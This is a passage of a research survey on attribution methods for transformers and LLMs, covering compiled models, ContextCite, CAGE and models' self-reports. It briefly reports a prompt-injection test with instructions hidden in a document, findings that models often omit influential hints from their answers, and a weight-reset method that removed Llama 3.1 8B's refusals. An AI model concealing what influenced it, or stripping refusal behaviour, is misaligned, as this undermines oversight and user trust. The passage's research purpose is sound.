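A researcher who writes a model's weights directly knows what the model does. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a short, readable program into a transformer, and proposes using such models to test gradient-based attribution, among other methods. *TracrBench* (2024) used language models to write more of these programs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) counts 121 programs in one collection and 86 in another, whose transformers are meant to be more realistic. *TracrBench* warns that a method can succeed on a compiled transformer and fail on a trained one. A method that works on trained transformers should also work on compiled ones, so compiled transformers are better for ruling out methods than for developing them.

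Lee and colleagues built much smaller networks by hand, each with one simple behaviour, and found that the ranking of methods depended on the behaviour. When a network computed a logical "or", integrated gradients matched the expected scores exactly and gradient times input was furthest from them. When some features cancelled the effect of others, sampled Shapley values had an average error of 0.055, compared with 0.175 for integrated gradients.

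The hand-built networks also exposed a software fault. DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on a network where it should have had none. Lee and colleagues found that a popular library was applying a normalization step to the wrong output, and the error disappeared when they fixed this. With an ordinary trained model, they could hardly have told whether the error came from the model, the method or the code.

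But knowing the mechanism doesn't determine the right scores. Lee and colleagues mostly derived their reference scores by replacing inputs with a baseline value, which already assumes a view of what responsibility means. The toy classifier's mechanism is also completely known, yet researchers could defend scores of 0, 1/2 or 1 for "superb".

### When the test picks the winner

In the doctoral dissertation *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, Serrano (2024) tested whether the choice of known evidence changes which method performs better. Serrano compared the gradient norm (L1) with gradient times input on three language models of about 7 billion parameters. The first test used odd but grammatical sentences from the BLiMP dataset, such as "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", where "A" and "niece" are the evidence for a singular verb. In the second,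 each model wrote sentences of this kind itself, so that the text would be more familiar to it. In the third, the models wrote sentences naming a book and its main character, where the title is the evidence for the character's name.

The score is the share of the preceding tokens that a reader has to check, in ranked order, to reach the first piece of evidence. Lower is better, and each cell gives the gradient norm first and a random order second:

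| Model | Grammar, BLiMP | Grammar, model's own sentences | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.35, 0.53 | 0.34, 0.44 | 0.34, 0.21 |
| Mistral | 0.32, 0.53 | 0.21, 0.45 | 0.26, 0.15 |
| OLMo | 0.50, 0.54 | 0.52, 0.41 | 0.38, 0.24 |

A developer using Llama 2 or Mistral would have chosen the gradient norm after either grammar test and rejected it after the book test. The book test gave no reason to prefer gradient times input either, since it did about as well as a random order. The book sentences were longer, but splitting them by length didn't explain the reversal. Serrano concludes that the evidence in a test should resemble the evidence a developer expects to look for.

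Another difference between the tests may explain part of the reversal. In the grammar tests, the methods had to explain why the model preferred one form of a verb to the other, while in the book test they had to explain why it produced the name at all. In "The main character of The Wonderful Wizard of Oz is Dorothy", the words "main character" help explain why the next word is a name, but a method that ranks them first loses points. One of the three sets of book sentences also had only 38 examples.

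A related limitation is that planted shortcuts are simpler than most natural evidence. A single token that decides the label is both necessary and sufficient for the prediction, so nearly every definition of responsibility picks it out. This makes the answer key hard to dispute, but the test can't show which definition a method follows when evidence is redundant. For example, removing one token at a time finds a lone trigger but misses both of the redundant words of praise in the toy review.

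The model may use the rest of the text as well as the shortcut. Suppose #1 adds 6 to the logit for a positive verdict and "dreadful" subtracts 2. The verdict always follows #1, so the model passes the verification step, although "dreadful" also affected the probability. Bastings and colleagues got very similar results on texts where the shortcut always contradicted the original label, so judging the top of the ranking seems safe. Their precision measure doesn't check whether the scores further down are right.

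### From a planted token to an ordinary review

The gradient norm's precision of 0.99 on BERT means that, when a planted token decided the label, the method almost always ranked it first. A developer reading an ordinary heatmap needs to know how likely it is that the darkest token decided the verdict, which this precision does not measure. Every heatmap has a darkest token, even if the verdict depended on twenty words. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 predictions each depend on a single word, and the method ranks that word first in 99 of them. Then the darkest token decided the verdict alone in only 99 of the 1,000 heatmaps, or about 10 percent.

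The developer can say that if this classifier were deciding by a single odd word, this method, with these settings, would very probably have ranked that word at the top. If no odd word repeatedly ranks at the top across many heatmaps, the developer has fairly good evidence against a simple shortcut. The developer can conclude much less about a verdict that depends on a whole paragraph, or about a model of a different design.

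Two methods can pass the same test and still disagree about an ordinary sentence. On BERT, the gradient norm and LIME both found nearly all the single-token shortcuts in film-review sentences. But Bastings and colleagues print an example from the same dataset in which the gradient norm gives "eastwood" the highest score and LIME gives it the lowest. The methods may disagree less than they seem to, because the gradient norm has no sign and LIME's score could mean that the name counted against the classifier's prediction. To check whether the name matters, a developer would have to replace it with other names, in that review and many others, and see whether the predictions change.

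## Responsibility when a model writes text and reasons

When a chatbot returns several paragraphs, a researcher who asks which prompt tokens were responsible has to decide whether to explain the whole response or a part of it. Because the model's output is fed back as input while it generates the rest, earlier sentences are also causes of later ones.

### Choosing what to explain

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of both problems. A language model receives a document that mentions a person born in 1990, then writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old."

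A researcher could explain why the model wrote a single token, such as "34". At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, so writing one token is a classification with tens of thousands of classes. Gradients, deletion and the other methods for classifiers apply without changes, but users rarely ask about one token.

A second option is to explain a fixed response. The researcher changes the prompt and recalculates how probable the same words would have been, without letting the model write anything new. For a response $R = (r_1, \dots, r_T)$ to a prompt $P$,

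$$\log p(R \mid P) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(r_t \mid P, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

To explain only "He is 34 years old", the researcher adds up the terms for that sentence and leaves the first sentence in place. Because this measures exact wording, a "use digits" instruction in the prompt gets a high score if removing it makes "thirty-four" more likely than "34", although the person's age doesn't depend on the instruction.

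The third option is to explain the meaning. The model writes new responses to the altered prompt, and the researcher checks whether they still imply the original statement. This is closer to what most users want to know, but a person or program has to judge whether two texts agree and can get it wrong.

### Averaging over the tokens that could have been there

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score each prompt token by its effect on a fixed response:

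$$A_i = \log \frac{p(R \mid P)}{\sum_v p(R \mid P_{i \to v})\, B_i(v)}$$

Here $P_{i \to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ at position $i$, and $B_i(v)$ is the probability of $v$ at that position given the rest of the prompt. The denominator averages over every token in the vocabulary, so position $i$ is never left empty. Language models predict each token only from the ones before it, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to compute $B_i(v)$. They multiply the probability of $v$ given the earlier tokens by the probability of the later tokens given $v$ and the earlier tokens, then divide by the sum of this product over the vocabulary.

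One of their prompts asks when the Cassini space probe was launched. Suppose, to keep the sum short, that only three words could stand in the place of "launched":

| Word | Likelihood in this position | Probability of the response "1997" |
|---|---|---|
| launched | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| built | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| named | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The average is 0.48 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.55, so "launched" scores $\log(0.8/0.55) = 0.37$.

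A negative score means that the response would have been more probable, on average, with another token. In one test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a muddled reply to a prompt that began with "Passage". The model's tokenizer splits this word into two tokens, and the second, "age", had a negative score. The model ranked "entence" higher in that position. Changing "Passage" to either "Sentence" or "Passentence" produced a coherent reply, so the negative score had marked a real weakness in the prompt.

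However, a token that the rest of the prompt makes predictable can't score highly. The average always includes the original token $p_i$, so $A_i$ is never more than $-\log B_i(p_i)$. If the context makes a token 90 percent certain, its score is at most 0.11, however much the response depends on it. The score therefore measures what a token adds to the rest of the prompt. Computing the full sum also takes a lot of compute, since the model must run once for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Shilpika and colleagues tried the method on seven prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, which is too small a test to show how accurate the scores are.

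### Removing sentences at random

Testing every token this way is impractical for a long document. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, usually scores sentences instead:

1. Split the document into sentences.
2. Make 32 copies of it, keeping each sentence in each copy with a probability of one half.
3. For each copy, calculate the probability $f$ of the original response and convert it to a logit, $\log \frac{f}{1-f}$.
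4. Fit a linear function that predicts the logit from which sentences are present, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The weight of a sentence is its score.

This method is LIME with equal weight for every altered copy. The penalty reduces the number of copies needed, because most statements depend on only a few sentences. In theory, that number grows as $k \log d$, where $d$ is the number of sentences in the document and $k$ is the number that affect the response. In one example, 32 copies were enough for a document of 98 sentences.

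Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries. With 32 copies, its scores predicted the effects of removing random sets of sentences better than attention weights, gradients or removing one sentence at a time. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. In a separate test with a known answer, they hid instructions in a document to take over the model's reply, and ContextCite ranked the hidden text first more than 95 percent of the time. The predictions were less accurate when they scored single words, which they suggest is because words depend on each other more than sentences do, as "not" and "bad" do.

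Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe their scores as measuring how "responsible" each source is for a statement. They call this contributive attribution and distinguish it from corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support the statement. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence is responsible for the error but doesn't support it. A chatbot's citations are usually meant to be corroborative, so a user can't assume the answer came from the cited page.

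The linear function fails when several sentences contain the same information, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected. Suppose five sentences each give the person's birth year, and the logit falls by $L$ only if all five are missing. Each sentence then makes a difference only in the one copy in 16 that lacks the other four. Without the penalty, each sentence would score $L/16$, and the five scores would add up to less than a third of the total effect.

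Removing one sentence at a time would do worse, giving all five a score of 0. That older approach is still used, and *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation it needs, for example by running the removals on a smaller model, but loses some accuracy.

### Tracing influence through earlier sentences

ContextCite may also find no source for "He is 34 years old", even though the document led to that answer through the earlier sentence "He was born in 1990". ContextCite leaves the earlier sentence in the response when it removes the document, so the model can still get the year from it.

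*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces such indirect influence. Its framework, CAGE, applies any attribution method to each token or sentence the model wrote, counting both the prompt and the earlier output as inputs. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each token or sentence add up to 1.

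Suppose the prompt also gives the current year, 2024. Made-up scores for the example might be:

| Written sentence | Influence of "1990" in the document | Influence of "2024" in the prompt | Influence of the first written sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was born in 1990. | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| He is 34 years old. | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The influence of "1990" reaches the answer in three steps:

1. The model reads "1990" in the document and writes its first sentence. The document's "1990" has 0.9 of the influence on that sentence.
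2. The model reads its first sentence and writes "He is 34 years old". The first sentence has 0.6 of the influence on this answer, and the document's "1990" has no direct influence.
3. CAGE multiplies along the path, so "1990" gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of the credit for the answer. The other token, "2024", gets 0.4 directly and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 indirectly, which makes 0.46.

A method that keeps only the direct influence of the prompt would give all of the credit to "2024". For longer texts, CAGE puts the scores in a matrix $A$ and adds up the paths of every length:

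$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The sum ends because a token can't influence an earlier one. The procedure resembles attention rollout, but its steps run from one piece of text to the next instead of from layer to layer.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct influence for five attribution methods. They replaced prompt sentences in order of score and measured how quickly the original output became improbable. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons on MorehopQA, where each answer takes several steps of reasoning, and Facts, where the model repeats some of the statements in a list. These comparisons covered two models and two versions of the measure. The average gain was 11 percent and the largest was 30 percent, but some gains were tiny, such as a drop from 0.185 to 0.184 in the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. CAGE also did better in all 40 comparisons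 on arithmetic word problems, with an average gain of 16 percent.

In another test on the arithmetic problems, Walker and Ewetz inserted "Unrelated sentence." among the real sentences and counted how many of the real ones received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons and raised this count by 40 percent on average. In the largest improvement, the proportion of real sentences with a roughly equal share rose from 0.196 to 0.458, which is still less than half. The measure assumes that the model relied about equally on every sentence of the original problem, which nobody checked.

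CAGE's multiplication relies on the strong assumption that the influences on an intermediate sentence carry over to the answer in the same proportions. Walker and Ewetz scored sentences instead of tokens to save computation, so if the model had written "He was born in Lisbon in 1990", the document's mention of Lisbon would receive some of the credit for "34". Setting negative scores to zero also hides any source that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz explain that signed scores can oscillate or cancel along the paths, and that allowing them made the results worse.

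Tracing matters more as the chain of generated text gets longer. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence backwards through conversations in which a model repeatedly condenses or transforms earlier text. It finds 82 to 94 percent of the original sources on four models, while methods that process the whole conversation in a single pass find 11 to 38 percent. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) also adds up direct and indirect paths of influence, for models that reason about images as well as text.

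Researchers can avoid multiplying scores by having the model generate the text again. *Thought Anchors* (2025) does this for the sentences of a model's written reasoning. It restarts the model many times just before a sentence and keeps the runs in which the new sentence has a different meaning, because the preceding text often leads the model to write nearly the same sentence again. The importance of the original sentence is how much the final answers change in those runs. The idea can still return later in a run, so *Thought Branches* (2025) counts only the runs in which it never reappears. By this measure, a sentence can be important even if removing it once changes nothing.

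### When the model already knows the answer

A model can also still state a fact after it is removed from the prompt, because the model learned it in training. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, gave models lists of facts about people from Wikipedia and told them to write biographies from those facts alone. They trained a small network to pick the prompt sentences responsible for a given sentence of the biography, using only the model's inputs and outputs. They then removed the chosen sentences, had the model write again, and used another program to check whether the new text still implied the original sentence.

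On a scale from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (implied), Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.62 with only the chosen sentences and 0.51 without them. The other methods tested also left much of the meaning intact after removal. The paper's explanation is that models can fill in plausible text from memory.

Memory is probably only part of the reason. The judging program had to choose between "implied" and "contradicted", so a biography that omitted the fact could have received a middling score. The results for exact wording also suggest this. When Rezaee and colleagues removed the facts whose words best matched the target sentence, the score for meaning was still 0.54, but the probability of the original words fell much further, to 0.20 on a scale where 0 is an empty prompt and 1 is the full one. How severe the effect of a removal looks therefore depends on which output the researcher chose to explain.

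In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) controlled what the model knew by further training three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then gave the models 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from that collection and three that had not been part of the training. After the training, scores fell for ContextCite and two other methods based on the response's probability. The rankings of the passages also changed, and the overlap between old and new rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

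Trinh and colleagues call the scores after the training unfaithful, because a passage that supported the answer before the training still supports it afterwards. But if responsibility means necessity, a score near 0 is correct, because a model that has learned the fact no longer needs the passage. Such a score doesn't show that the model ignored the passage. Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to distinguish between passages the model had learned and passages that were new to it. The best method was right 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

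Evidence from inside models suggests that they often use a passage even when they could answer without it. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a classifier that uses a model's internal state to predict whether an answer came from the text or from memory. When either source would have been enough, it attributed 87.1 percent of answers to the text. The classifier makes mistakes, especially when the right answer appears in an unrelated passage. But if it is roughly right, removal tests miss most of the text's influence in such cases.

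This case is like the review that contains both "superb" and "moving", except that the second source is in the model's weights. A researcher can delete both words from the review but cannot as easily delete a fact from a trained model.

### What the model reports about its own answer

It would take less work to ask the model what it relied on than to measure it. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers to that question with measured influence. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and suggests Sydney, and the model answers "Sydney". The researchers ask the question four more times without the suggestion. If the model answers "Sydney" at most once, the suggestion counts as influential. If it answers "Sydney" three or four times, the suggestion counts as not influential. If it does so twice, the case is not scored. A suggestion that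 the model didn't follow also counts as not influential.

The model has to end each answer with a line that names the information it relied on, or "none". It can make two kinds of error:

- **Omission:** the information was influential, but the line doesn't name it.
- **False attribution:** the line names information that was not influential.

Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of the two error rates, so a model scores 0.50 if it always names the suggestion, if it never does, or if it guesses at random.

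Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them named the suggestion in only 1 to 31 percent of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini named it in 71 percent of such cases, but also in 65 percent of the cases where it had not changed the answer. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 55 and 23 percent.

Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models to do better, with a method they call CREDIT. They collected each model's own answers, measured the influence of the information by removing it, and corrected only the final line before using the answers as training examples. These are the results for user suggestions on new questions:

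| Model | Omissions before | Omissions after | False attributions before | False attributions after | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 14% | 1% | 14% | 0.49 to 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 6% | 21% | 14% | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66% | 7% | 14% | 20% | 0.60 to 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56% | 19% | 19% | 12% | 0.62 to 0.85 |

The improvement is large, but these totals somewhat overstate how well the trained models do. A rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer matches it would score 0.76 to 0.89 without access to the model, because models rarely give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. Answers that agree with the suggestion are a harder test, since the rule is useless there. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77 on these answers. Training also didn't carry over to every kind of information.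 Qwen3-8B hardly improved (0.62 to 0.63) when the suggested answer was in the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model.

Like other removal tests, the measure of influence can miss information that the model used but didn't need. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 false attributions by the trained Qwen3-8B and found that 48 named information without which the model would have given the same answer. They acknowledge that such information may still have reinforced the answer. If models often take an answer from the prompt even when they already know it, some of these attributions may accurately describe what happened and be false only under a definition that requires the answer to depend on the information.

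A model could also produce a correct statement without a record of how it reached the answer. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) lists three possibilities: the model could reread the document, compare the answer with its own knowledge, or use information it stored while answering. Only the last would use such a record.

### Hints in the reasoning and in the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning tends to mention influences that the answer leaves out. *Lie to Me* (2026) counts how often open models acknowledged hints in each:

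| Model | Acknowledged in the reasoning | Acknowledged in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives overall figures of 87.5 percent for the reasoning and 28.6 percent for the answers. Both sets of figures come from keyword searches, which can't distinguish reasoning that follows a hint from reasoning that mentions and rejects it. The figures show that the reasoning contains more information about hints than the answers do, but not that the reasoning correctly identifies which hints changed the answer.

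Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning, and checked the reasoning against measured influence. The reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but it still omitted 20 percent of the influential suggestions and wrongly acknowledged 32 percent of the others. The same model's final answers omitted all the influential suggestions, and their balanced accuracy stayed at 0.50. The training would therefore help a developer who reads the reasoning, but not a user who sees only the answer.

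### Tokens, sentences or internal features

Some researchers think input tokens are the wrong thing to score. Rezaee and colleagues prefer sentences because a sentence expresses a complete thought, while a token may mean little out of context. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, look inside the model instead, because much of its computation never appears in words. Their method learns a ranking of internal components. At each training step, it leaves a random number of the top components alone, largely replaces the others with their values from a different input, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original output. They also ranked weights, which a heatmap of a prompt cannot show. After ranking those that changed when Llama 3.1 8B was trained to follow instructions, they stopped the model refusing requests by resetting 1 percent of its weights to their earlier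 values, and it kept its other abilities.

Sentences and tokens differ mostly in resolution. A sentence's score measures the same thing as a token's score, but for a larger piece of text. Scoring sentences makes long documents manageable and keeps phrases like "not bad" together, but it is too coarse for the example in which Lisbon gets credit for "34". To find out whether the year mattered, a user has to change "1990" to "1980" and leave the rest of the sentence alone.

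A model's internal components may show whether it calculated a person's age by subtracting 1990 from 2024 or had memorized it, which token scores can't show. But users can't read or edit a component. Someone who wants to correct a wrong age needs to know which words in the document led to it, so an internal explanation is of little use to them until somebody connects it to the text.

Dividing credit among components is no easier than dividing it among words. Arora and colleagues point out that the separate effects of components, like those of words, need not add up to their combined effect.
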